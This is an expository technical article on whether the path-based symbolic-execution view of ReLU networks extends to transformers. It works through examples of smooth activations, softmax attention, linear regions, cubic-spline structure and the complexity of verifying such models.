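# How far the path view of ReLU networks extends to GELU, SiLU, softmax and attention

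## What is a path in a ReLU network, and what does a transformer compute instead?

A neural network maps one list of numbers to another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each resulting number. One common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero otherwise. A ReLU network resembles a computer program full of if-statements, because each input determines which units are on and which are off, and the rest of the computation is then linear algebra. Researchers in software verification noticed this resemblance and applied their methods for analysing programs to neural networks.

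The transformers behind present-day language models use other components, chiefly smooth activation functions and attention, and it is not obvious that anything in them switches. This matters to anyone who wants to prove how a network behaves rather than just test it. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives examples of properties one might want to prove: that small changes to an image never change its classification, that a loan decision ignores gender, or that a small network can safely replace a large one. For ReLU networks, the paths offer a way to settle such questions exactly.

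### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program with its input left as a variable, whereas an ordinary test picks a specific value. It follows both branches of each if-statement and records the conditions the input must satisfy to reach them. For example, a program might read a number x, set y to 2x if x > 3 and to x + 1 otherwise, and then raise an alarm if y > 10. The path through "x > 3" and then "y > 10" requires x > 3 and 2x > 10, so x > 5. The path through "x ≤ 3" and then "y > 10" requires x ≤ 3 and x + 1 > 10, which no number satisfies.

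*Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) defines the path condition as the set of constraints that a path places on the program's initial values. Every input that meets the condition makes the program follow that path, so one symbolic run covers many real ones. The program behaves correctly if every path does. A path can never execute if its condition has no solution, which constraint solvers check by searching for values that satisfy the constraints or showing that none exist.

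The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches, because each branch can split the analysis in two. A loop whose stopping condition depends on the input can even generate infinitely many paths. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) explains this problem, which practitioners call path explosion. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still counts it among the core challenges, and analysis tools typically limit how many times they unroll a loop.

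### From if-statements to activation patterns

Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the technique to image classifiers. They noted that neural networks typically contain no branches, are highly nonlinear, and, with thousands of units, are too large for existing symbolic tools. ReLU addresses the first two obstacles because it can be written as a branch that returns the input if it is greater than zero and returns zero otherwise, which makes the network linear along each path. Their tool, DeepCheck, translates a whole network into such a program and runs it on one image, which limits the work to a single path. During the run, it tracks coefficients for how each unit's value depends on each pixel, and resets them to zero if the unit is off. At the end, each output is an explicit linear expression in the pixels, valid for every image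 that takes the same path.

They then looked for images on the same path with a different label. The network was a small handwritten-digit classifier with 784 input pixels and 92% accuracy. They fixed every pixel but one and used a solver to search for a value of that pixel that kept every unit in its current state but made another digit's output the largest. All ten images they tried, one per digit, had at least one such pixel, and one image had 47. The network can therefore change its answer without any unit switching, because the answer depends on which of several linear expressions is largest. The search covered only the original image's path, so finding nothing would not have ruled out a vulnerability on a neighbouring path.

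Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, formally defined the network's counterpart of a path. For a given input, the activation pattern is the function that labels each hidden unit true (on) if its ReLU leaves the incoming number unchanged, and false (off) if it does not. A unit whose input is exactly zero counts as on under this definition but as off in Gopinath and colleagues' code. The unit outputs zero either way, so the choice only affects which pattern is assigned to inputs on the boundary. The path condition of a pattern is the set of inequalities, one per unit, that an input must satisfy to produce that pattern.

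### A network worked by hand

Bollig gives a network with two inputs and three ReLU units that computes the larger of its inputs:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2),\quad f = h_1 + h_2 - h_3.$$

Feed in (3, 1). The three units receive 2, 1 and −1, so the activation pattern is (on, on, off). The path condition is

$$x_1 - x_2 \ge 0,\qquad x_2 \ge 0,\qquad -x_2 < 0,$$

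which simplifies to x₁ ≥ x₂ > 0. Every input in that wedge of the plane takes the same path. On it h₁ is x₁ − x₂, h₂ is x₂ and h₃ is zero, so f = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. In matrix form, the pattern becomes a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

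Three units allow 2³ = 8 patterns, but here only four of them fill an area of the plane. The second and third units receive x₂ and −x₂, so they are never both off, and they are both on only along the line x₂ = 0. The four patterns produce only two functions, x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ elsewhere.

A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. This network has four full-sized patterns and two linear regions. Authors use "linear region" in several ways that are not equivalent, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces some confusion and minor errors in earlier work to this inconsistency.

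Working out the paths is more useful when nobody designed the weights. Bollig gives a second network of the same shape whose hidden units receive 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂ and 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂, and whose output is 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07. It is hard to see from the weights what the network computes. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), which suggests that it also computes the maximum. The paths confirm part of this guess. At (3, 2) all three units are on and the network equals 0.994x₁ − 0.002x₂ + 0.07. At (4, 9) the third unit is off and the network equals −0.005x₁ + 0.997x₂ + 0.07. But listing the paths for positive inputs also reveals a third, which neither test input takes. When x₂ is less than about one eleventh of x₁, the second unit is off and the network equals 1.078x₁ − 0.951x₂ + 0.07. At (10, 0) the output is 10.85, where the true maximum is 10, and the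 error grows roughly in proportion to x₁.

### Three properties behind the analogy

Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) turned this hand calculation into formal rules in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*. Their symbolic run tracks the remaining part of the network, and the affine function and path condition built up so far. At a layer of weights, it composes the new affine map with the old one. At a ReLU unit, it splits into two branches. One keeps the function and adds the inequality "this unit's input is at least zero" to the path condition. The other sets that unit's row to zero and adds the opposite inequality. They prove, using three properties, that the result agrees with the network on every input.

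A network with N hidden ReLU units has at most 2ᴺ patterns. Every path ends because a feed-forward network contains no loops, whereas ordinary programs don't guarantee this. Still, thirty units already allow about a billion patterns, and Sun and colleagues call covering all patterns of a practical network intractable.

On each pattern the function is affine. Write Wₖ for the weights of layer k and Dₖ for the diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that records which of its units are on. For a network with L layers of weights, the output is

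$$f(x) = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1\, x + c,$$

where the constant c collects the biases and depends only on the pattern. Composing affine functions gives an affine function, so depth does no harm.

The inputs that share a pattern form a polyhedron, a set cut out by finitely many flat boundaries. For first-layer units, this follows directly because each unit's condition is a linear inequality in the inputs. For deeper units, it also depends on the affine property. Suppose we add a unit ReLU(f − 1) after the maximum network above. On the path (on, on, off), f equals x₁, so the new unit's condition is x₁ ≥ 1. On the path (off, on, off), f equals x₂, so the condition is x₂ ≥ 1. The unit's boundary is straight within each path and bends where the path changes. Schlüter and colleagues prove that each input belongs to exactly one of the polyhedra defined by the path conditions. A linear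 region may join several of these polyhedra and need not be a polyhedron itself. For example, ReLU(min(x₁, x₂)), which a small ReLU network can compute, is zero on an L-shaped set made up of three of the plane's four quadrants.

Polyhedra are useful because linear programming, the standard method for maximising or minimising a linear function under linear inequalities, runs in polynomial time. Suppose we want to prove that the maximum network's output never exceeds 4 when both inputs lie between 0 and 4. On the path (on, on, off), we maximise x₁ subject to the path condition and the input limits, and get 4. On (off, on, off), we maximise x₂ and again get 4. The remaining patterns touch the square of allowed inputs only along its lower edge, where the same bounds hold because the network is continuous. Solving two small linear programs is therefore enough to prove the bound for all of the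 infinitely many inputs in the square.

Sun and colleagues use the same method for testing. They take an existing test input, copy its pattern up to a chosen unit, flip that unit, and use a linear program to find the nearest input that produces the altered pattern or show that none exists. This requires a distance that a linear program can express, such as the largest change to any single coordinate, which rules out Euclidean distance. Checking one path this way takes little computation, but there are many paths, and the verification problem for ReLU networks in general is NP-complete.

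### What a transformer block computes

A language model first turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector of real numbers. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Write xₜ for the vector at position t. In a common arrangement, one block performs two steps:

$$h_t = x_t + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x_1),\dots,\mathrm{Norm}(x_t)),\qquad x_t' = h_t + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_t)).$$

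FFN is a feed-forward network applied to each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Bollig's version normalises after each addition instead of before. The additions and weight matrices are affine, so they cause no difficulty. The formulas for the other parts follow, each with the property it puts in doubt.

**Smooth activation functions.** ReLU can be written as z·g(z), where the factor g(z), the gate, is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) and SiLU (sigmoid linear unit) keep the form and change the gate:

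$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z),\qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below z. At z = 1 ReLU returns 1, GELU 0.841 and SiLU 0.731; at z = −1 they return 0, −0.159 and −0.269. The GELU and SiLU gates take a continuous range of values, so the number of gate patterns may not be finite.

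**SwiGLU.** This form of feed-forward network sends its input through two weight matrices side by side and multiplies the results entry by entry, an operation written ⊙:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x\big).$$

With a single input and all weights equal to 1 it computes x²σ(x). The product threatens the affine pieces.

**Query-key scores.** An attention head has three learned matrices, Q, K and V. From each position's vector, here taken after normalisation, they produce a query Qxₜ, a key Kxₜ and a value Vxₜ. The attention score of position i, seen from position t, is

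$$s_{ti} = \frac{(Qx_t)\cdot(Kx_i)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where d is the length of the key vectors. Since the input appears on both sides of the dot product, any later comparison of scores endangers the flat boundaries.

**Softmax.** This function turns a position's scores into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$a_{ti} = \frac{e^{s_{ti}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{tj}}}.$$

In a model that generates text from left to right, the sum runs only over positions up to t. Softmax turns scores of 3, 7 and 4 into weights of about 0.017, 0.936 and 0.047. No weight is exactly zero, so the finite count is again in doubt.

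**Value mixing.** The head's output at position t is the weighted average

$$y_t = \sum_i a_{ti}\,Vx_i.$$

A layer usually runs several heads in parallel and combines their outputs with one more matrix. The attention weights and values both depend on the input, and attention multiplies the two, so the layer may not be piecewise affine even apart from the nonlinearity of softmax.

**RMSNorm.** Root-mean-square normalisation divides a vector by its typical size and rescales each coordinate by a learned factor γⱼ:

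$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \frac{\gamma_j\,x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

Here n is the number of entries in the vector and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every γⱼ is 1 and ε is negligible, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). Because of this division, the network may no longer be piecewise affine.

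## Does a GELU or SiLU unit still take a branch?

A ReLU unit branches because its gate takes only the values 0 and 1. The GELU and SiLU gates rise gradually from 0 to 1 as the pre-activation z, the number that the unit receives, increases:

| z | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU gate | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU gate, Φ(z) | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.999 |
| SiLU gate, σ(z) | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.953 |

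Both smooth gates satisfy g(z) + g(−z) = 1, so one formula gives the distance from ReLU on either side of zero:

$$|\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z\,g(z)| = |z|\,g(-|z|).$$

This gap peaks at about 0.17 for GELU, near |z| = 0.75, and at about 0.28 for SiLU, near |z| = 1.28. As a share of the pre-activation, the gap is g(−|z|), which falls as |z| grows. At |z| = 1 the share is 16% for GELU and 27% for SiLU. At |z| = 3 it is 0.1% and 5%, and at |z| = 10 it is below 0.01% even for SiLU. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which introduced GELU, notes this convergence and also shows that GELU approaches ReLU as the standard deviation of the normal distribution behind Φ goes to zero.

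A network with large pre-activations would therefore behave almost like a ReLU network. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (Rossi, 2026) provides some evidence on how large pre-activations are. Rossi trained small language models with a gate that is exactly 0 below −β, exactly 1 above β, and rises in a straight line in between. At β ≈ 1.25 the unit has the same curvature as GELU at zero, so the share of pre-activations between −β and β suggests how often a GELU-like unit's gate is partly open. On three text datasets that share was between 79% and 95%, and fewer than 1% of pre-activations lay above β. When training could also adjust β, it settled between 0.70 and 1.02, but 74% to 88% of pre-activations still fell inside the narrower range. These models had only four to six blocks, and Rossi measured a substitute for GELU. Still, the results give no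 reason to treat partly open gates as rare exceptions near the boundary.

### Why no linear region survives

The graph of a single GELU or SiLU unit is not straight on any interval, because its second derivative is zero at only two points. For GELU, the second derivative is (2 − z²)φ(z), where φ is the standard normal density, and it is zero only at z = ±√2. For SiLU, the two zeros are near z = ±2.4.

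A network adds many units together, however, and their curvature can cancel. For example,

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) - \mathrm{GELU}(-z) = z\,\Phi(z) + z\,\Phi(-z) = z.$$

The two curved units above combine into an exactly straight line for every z. A property called real-analyticity explains why the cancellation cannot hold over only part of the range of z. It also prevents a large network from being exactly linear in one region of its input space and curved elsewhere.

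A function is real-analytic if, around every point, it equals its Taylor series, the infinite polynomial built from its derivatives at that point. This is stronger than smoothness, which only requires derivatives of every order. The function that equals e^(−1/z) for positive z and zero elsewhere is smooth but not real-analytic. Because it is flat on half the line, units of that kind could produce linear regions.

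The components of a transformer do meet the stronger condition. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is a quotient of real-analytic functions whose denominator is never zero. This covers the sigmoid function σ, which divides by 1 + e^(−z), and softmax, which divides by a sum of positive exponentials. Φ is the integral of a real-analytic function, so it is real-analytic too. Many programs replace Φ with a formula from Hendrycks and Gimpel that uses the hyperbolic tangent, which is also real-analytic. Normalisation takes a square root, which is real-analytic only for positive numbers, so it meets the condition only if a small constant ε is added under the root. Without ε, normalising a single number x would create a real branch, because x/√x² is −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x.

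Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic, so each block built from such components is real-analytic, and so is the whole model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) works through this step by step for a fixed prompt length. The mask that stops a position from attending to later ones keeps the function real-analytic, because each position can still attend to itself and the softmax denominator stays positive. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) makes the same argument for transformers with GELU or SiLU. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also relies on this argument, and notes that its results apply most directly to models with GELU or SiLU, softmax and LayerNorm, a relative of RMSNorm that first subtracts the average. Two of these papers use the property to study whether different prompts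 can produce the same internal vector, but it also rules out linear regions.

Suppose a model f equals an affine function Ax + b throughout some small ball of inputs. The difference f(x) − (Ax + b) is real-analytic and is zero in the ball. If it stopped being zero somewhere along a straight line out of the ball, there would be a last point up to which it was zero. All its derivatives along the line would be zero at that point, so its Taylor series there would be zero too. The difference would then stay zero a little further on, which is a contradiction. The model therefore equals Ax + b along every line out of the ball, and these lines reach every input.

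That leaves the possibility of a transformer that is affine on its whole input space. Many transformers normalise the final vector before computing scores for the next token, which bounds the scores however large the inputs are. A bounded affine function is constant, so such a model can be affine everywhere only if it gives the same scores for every input. Any useful model of this kind therefore has no linear region with any volume, though it can still be affine along particular lines or surfaces. This argument concerns the continuous space of vectors that a model can process. Real prompts are isolated points in that space because the vocabulary is finite.

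### One path with a hard formula

The network from the previous section that computes the larger of two inputs shows what replaces the paths. If its three ReLU units become GELU units, the second and third together contribute exactly x₂, by the cancellation above. With d = x₁ − x₂, the output is

$$f = x_2 + d\,\Phi(d) = \Phi(d)\,x_1 + \bigl(1-\Phi(d)\bigr)\,x_2.$$

At (3, 1) this gives 2.95, where the ReLU network gives 3. The error is never more than 0.17.

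As a program, the ReLU network has several paths with easy formulas. The GELU network is straight-line code with a hard formula and a single path, whose condition every input satisfies. A transformer likewise has one path for each prompt length, which avoids path explosion but also removes the benefit of splitting the problem into paths. Linear programming bounded the ReLU network's output on a square of inputs, but it cannot handle Φ(d). A person can see that the bound still holds in this example because f is a weighted average of x₁ and x₂. A trained network has no such shortcut, and its formula has gates nested many layers deep.

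### Keeping the signs

One could still record whether each pre-activation is positive or negative. Like an activation pattern, this sign pattern sorts the inputs into finitely many classes, but inputs in the same class no longer share one affine function. For example, the GELU network has the signs (+, +, −) at both (3, 1) and (3, 2.9), but the derivative of its output with respect to x₁ is 1.09 at the first point and 0.58 at the second. In the ReLU network, the derivative is 1 at both points.

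The classes also lose their flat boundaries after the first layer. If we again add a unit that receives f − 1, its boundary is a smooth curve instead of two straight lines that meet at a corner, so checking whether any input produces a given sign pattern is no longer a linear problem.

The sign of a unit's pre-activation limits its output. A GELU unit with a negative pre-activation returns a number between −0.17 and 0, where ReLU returns exactly 0. In a layer with 3,000 units and output weights of about 0.02, these differences could add up to about 10 in the worst case.

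### Mixing regions instead of choosing one

Another way to keep the branches is to treat a half-open gate as a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel derived GELU this way, by multiplying the pre-activation z by a random number that is 1 with probability Φ(z) and 0 otherwise. The average result is zΦ(z). In the random version, every unit takes a branch on each run of the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that networks with this random switch as their only nonlinearity could learn to classify handwritten digits and speech sounds competitively. Rossi describes the same average as the average output of a unit that lets z through only if it exceeds a random threshold. A threshold fixed at zero gives ReLU, a normally distributed one gives GELU, and a logistic one gives SiLU.

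Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, reached SiLU by starting from regions. ReLU returns the larger of two affine functions, 0 and z, and each one is the larger in its own region. Their soft version treats the input as if it came from one of two overlapping clusters, one per region, and computes the probability of each. The probabilities turn out to be the softmax of the two values:

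$$\frac{e^0}{e^0+e^z} = 1-\sigma(z),\qquad \frac{e^z}{e^0+e^z} = \sigma(z).$$

Weighting the two affine functions by these probabilities gives (1 − σ(z))·0 + σ(z)·z, which is SiLU. They then add a parameter β between 0 and 1 that controls how decisive the choice is, and obtain the function

$$z\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,z\right).$$

At β = ½ this is SiLU. As β approaches 1 it becomes ReLU, and as β approaches 0 both regions receive equal weight, which gives the straight line z/2. Hendrycks and Gimpel give zσ(1.702z) as an approximation to GELU, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.63.

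The same idea extends to a whole feed-forward network. Let f_p(x) be the affine function that results from fixing every gate at 0 or 1 according to a pattern p. The output of the GELU or SiLU network is then exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_p \pi_p(x)\,f_p(x),$$

where π_p(x) multiplies together g(z) for each unit that is on in p and 1 − g(z) for each unit that is off. These weights are positive and add up to 1. For a ReLU network one pattern has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so the formula reduces to the familiar single region.

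This preserves the regions in a sense, but with N units, all 2ᴺ patterns contribute to the output for every input. They include patterns that the corresponding ReLU network could not produce at that input. In the maximum network, for example, the second and third units can both be off only where x₂ = 0, but the sum includes that pattern everywhere. No single pattern need dominate. If each of 100 units had a weight of 0.9 on one state and 0.1 on the other, the largest weight of any pattern would be only about 0.00003. Most importantly, the weights vary with x through the same smooth gates as before, so the sum is no easier to verify than the original formula. Holding the gates at their values for one input gives a linear map, but that map is guaranteed to match the network only at that input.

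### The polytope lens

Regions might still help people understand a network even if they do not help to verify it. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed describing networks by their polytopes, the polyhedral regions on which the activation pattern is constant. A more common approach takes the direction of an activation vector to indicate a concept and its length to indicate how strongly the concept is present. Black and colleagues objected that length can also affect meaning, because a longer vector may switch later units on or off. When they scaled up an image classifier's internal activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah.

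They tested the idea on the smallest version of GPT-2. They recorded whether each unit was above or below zero for tokens in a large collection of text, then grouped tokens with similar patterns. Many of the groups had a recognisable meaning. One in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. However, GPT-2 uses GELU, so these patterns only record signs and do not mark regions where the network computes a single affine function. The experiment shows that the signs retain a good deal of information about meaning. It is weaker evidence that the regions themselves matter, because nearby vectors share most of their signs, and a trained model often gives similar texts similar vectors.

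Another of their tests favoured directions over regions as the basic units of meaning. They extracted 64 directions from the activations in one layer of GPT-2 and compared them with the groups. The directions mostly kept a single meaning across many region boundaries, whereas their meaning might have changed if regions were the basic units.

The remaining tests used an image classifier with ReLU units, where the regions are exact. Black and colleagues found slightly more boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Even random weights produce regions, but an untrained network did not show this difference. Black and colleagues also expected the classifier's answer to change where boundaries were dense. When they scaled activations down, they found a dense shell of boundaries on the way to zero. But when they scaled activations up,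 the answer often changed where there were few boundaries.

Black and colleagues say that their arguments also apply to GELU and that they use piecewise linear functions for simplicity. They later acknowledge that smooth activations would make the edges of the polytopes "curvy or even 'blurred'", and refer to Balestriero and Baraniuk's soft regions. Their claim about GELU is too strong. Polytopes are appealing mainly because the network applies the same affine function throughout each one, and this is impossible with GELU wherever one draws the boundaries, because GELU is real-analytic. The weaker claim that the network treats nearby inputs similarly does carry over, but it is true of smooth functions in general and doesn't require regions.

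Normalisation is another reason to prefer directions. A transformer rescales each vector before a block processes it, which removes most of the information in the vector's length but preserves what a direction means. If meaning depended on a region that covered only certain lengths, rescaling could move the vector out of that region. A later blog post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, uses normalisation to argue that each direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layers has one meaning.

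One reasonable reply is that the two views are compatible. If ε is negligible, doubling a vector before RMSNorm leaves the next layer's pre-activations, and so their signs, unchanged. Each sign class then consists of whole rays from the origin, so it is a set of directions. The units after normalisation are still nonlinear, and an explanation still has to account for how they combine several directions at once. Black and colleagues presented polytopes as a modification of the directions view, and wrote that they were "not sure" whether the benefits justified the extra complexity.

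More recent work also complicates the case for directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some concepts occupy several dimensions and can't be split into independent single directions. In *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, the interpretability company Goodfire also rejects the view that everything networks represent is built from straight lines. Neither finding restores the case for regions, because a multidimensional or curved representation need not follow the boundaries where units change sign. Black and colleagues also left open how to define polytopes when attention multiplies activations from different positions.

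## What do the multiplications in a transformer do to the regions?

Suppose we replace a transformer's smooth activation functions and softmax with ReLU, and leave out normalisation for now. Attention is still an obstacle to linear regions because it multiplies queries by keys and then multiplies the resulting weights by values, and the queries, keys and values all depend on the input.

With ReLU in place of softmax, an attention head's output at position t is

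$$y_t = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(s_{ti})\,Vx_i.$$

The attention weights no longer have to add up to 1. A token with a negative score gets a weight of exactly zero, so each score now falls on one of ReLU's two branches. *Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) proves that ReLU attention keeps the expressive power of softmax transformers on sequences, so suitable parameters exist for the same tasks. This does not guarantee that training finds them, but Lai, Lim and Liu cite experiments in which replacing softmax with ReLU caused no noticeable loss in performance.

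### Attention as a cubic spline

A spline is a continuous function made of finitely many polynomial pieces. In *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (2024), Lai, Lim and Liu prove that ReLU attention is a cubic spline, so each piece has degree at most three. This means that each term multiplies at most three variables together, counting repeats, as in x₁²x₂.

Their definition starts from a finite list of polynomials and groups inputs by whether each polynomial is negative, zero or positive. A list of b polynomials gives at most 3ᵇ groups, and the function must equal a single polynomial on each group. Textbook splines usually have flat boundaries between pieces, but this definition also allows curved ones. Mathematicians call these more general functions semialgebraic splines.

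The proof uses the fact that multiplying two splines adds their degrees, while composing them multiplies their degrees. Queries, keys and values are affine functions of the input, so they have degree one. A score is the product of a query and a key, so it has degree two. Applying ReLU to the score leaves the degree at two and creates a boundary where the score is zero. Multiplying the result by a value raises the degree to three. A ReLU feed-forward network has degree one, so applying it after attention leaves the block at degree three. The residual connections don't raise the degree either.

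### Two tokens worked by hand

Let each token be a single number, and let the query at position t be (xₜ, 1), the key at position i be (xᵢ, −1) and the value be xᵢ. If we ignore the scaling by √d, the score is xₜxᵢ − 1. The output at the second position is then

$$y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1x_2 - 1)\,x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2^2 - 1)\,x_2.$$

The two scores give four activation patterns:

| Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 | Path condition | Output |
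|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁x₂ ≥ 1 and x₂² ≥ 1 | x₁²x₂ − x₁ + x₂³ − x₂ |
| on | off | x₁x₂ ≥ 1 and x₂² < 1 | x₁²x₂ − x₁ |
| off | on | x₁x₂ < 1 and x₂² ≥ 1 | x₂³ − x₂ |
| off | off | x₁x₂ < 1 and x₂² < 1 | 0 |

At (2, 0.8), for example, the scores are 0.6 and −0.36, so the pattern is (on, off) and the output is 1.2.

The boundary x₁x₂ = 1 is a hyperbola, so these path conditions do not describe polyhedra. One pattern can cover several separate areas. Both (2, 0.8) and (−2, −0.8) have the pattern (on, off), but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has the pattern (off, off). This can't happen in a ReLU network, because each pattern's region is a polyhedron, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

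Finiteness is the only one of the three properties behind the path analogy that still holds. The pieces are not affine and their boundaries are not flat, but there are finitely many of them, because a head has finitely many scores and each is on or off. With m scores there are at most 2ᵐ patterns, and usually fewer. Warren proved that m polynomials of degree D in n variables have at most (C·mD/n)ⁿ sign patterns, for some constant C, which is far below 2ᵐ when m is much larger than n. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) applies this theorem to polynomials in a model's weights, to estimate how many examples the model needs for learning, but the theorem holds equally for polynomials in the inputs.

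### Why linear programming no longer works

With a linear function and flat constraints, a point that no small step can improve is the best point overall, and linear programming relies on this. In the example, the function to maximise is cubic and the path condition is quadratic. Suppose both inputs lie between −2 and 2, and we want the largest output on the path (on, off). A search that starts at (−2, −0.8), where the output is −1.2, can climb to 0 at the hyperbola but no higher without leaving the path. In the other area with the same pattern, the output comes arbitrarily close to 2 near (2, 1). To prove that it has found the maximum, a solver must rule out better values everywhere on the path, including in areas its search never entered.

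In higher dimensions, even one path can be hard to analyze. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies a single softmax head with two tokens whose entries each vary within a fixed interval. Deciding whether the output can reach a given threshold is NP-hard, even if the values are constant. The proof uses the product of query and key to encode max-cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. A softmax head has only one path, so the difficulty must come from its formula, whereas in a ReLU network it comes from the number of paths. The same construction works for ReLU attention if we add a constant large enough to keep the score positive throughout.

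Two easier cases in Ataei's paper suggest that the query-key product causes the difficulty. If the scores can vary independently of one another and the values are fixed, sorting the tokens by value is enough to find the worst case. If the query is fixed, each score depends on only one token, and an efficient algorithm finds the worst case to any desired accuracy. Fixing the query also helps with ReLU attention, because each score becomes affine in its key's token and the boundaries become flat again, although the output is still quadratic. Assuming a fixed query is of limited use in a deep model, since changing an early token generally changes the queries in later layers.

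### How depth raises the degree

Each attention layer can multiply the degree by three, so a transformer with L layers of ReLU attention and ordinary ReLU feed-forward networks is a spline of degree at most 3ᴸ. For 12 layers, the number in the smallest GPT-2, the bound is 531,441.

The example shows that a network can reach this bound. The first token attends only to itself, so its output is x³ − x when |x| ≥ 1. A second identical layer turns this into

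$$(x^3-x)^3 - (x^3-x),$$

which has degree nine, wherever |x³ − x| ≥ 1. An input of 2 becomes 6 after one layer, 210 after two and 9,260,790 after three.

The path conditions grow too. If all the first-layer scores are on, the condition for the second token to attend to the first in layer two is

$$(x_1^3-x_1)(x_1^2x_2-x_1+x_2^3-x_2) \ge 1,$$

which has degree six. In general, a score in layer ℓ can have degree 2·3^(ℓ−1) in the original input. Lai and colleagues see the growth in degree as an advantage, because it lets a few layers represent complicated functions. For verification it is a cost.

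Writing out the polynomials soon becomes impractical. An affine function of two tokens with 768 entries each has 1,537 coefficients, a general cubic has about 606 million, and a general polynomial of degree nine has about 10²³. Solvers can avoid this expansion by giving each intermediate result its own variable and writing each multiplication as a quadratic constraint, which keeps the description short, though the solver must still handle every product.

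*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to verify a small transformer that warns drivers when a car is about to leave its lane. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and produces weights that add up to 1 but can be exactly zero. By the same count of degrees, sparsemax attention is also cubic on each piece. Their model had one layer and read ten time steps of driving data, of which only the last could vary. It still required about 700 quadratic constraints, although some of these came from the way they encoded sparsemax. A ReLU network of similar size required only linear constraints and on/off variables. On five test inputs, verifying the transformer averaged 2,367 seconds per input, with some runs reaching the one-hour limit. Tighter bounds and a search in stages reduced the average to 222 seconds.

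Other verifiers replace each product with linear bounds, which makes the problem easier but gives up exactness.

### Can a transformer compute every spline?

Lai and colleagues also asked whether the result holds in reverse. They proved that a ReLU transformer without normalisation can compute any function built from its inputs and constants by addition, multiplication and taking maximums. Attention supplies the multiplication through the identity

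$$xy = x\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - x\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-y).$$

Repeating this produces polynomials of any degree, and ReLU networks supply the maximums.

To extend this to every semialgebraic spline, they relied on the Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture. The conjecture, which has its roots in work from 1956, states that every continuous piecewise polynomial function is a maximum of minimums of finitely many polynomials. In *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is true for splines*, Lai and Lim (2025) proved it for pieces with flat boundaries. In *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false*, Lai, Lim and Ren (2026) disproved the general statement with a counterexample found with the help of AI models and checked in the proof language Lean.

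Their function takes two symmetric 5×5 matrices, or 30 numbers. It equals the smallest of 40 quadratic polynomials wherever that minimum and the determinant of the first matrix are both positive, and is zero elsewhere. The minimum can be positive only where the determinant is not zero, so the function is continuous. If it were a maximum of minimums of polynomials, the signs of finitely many polynomials of degree at most two would determine where it is positive. The determinant has degree five, and they prove that no such set of polynomials can determine its sign everywhere the minimum is positive.

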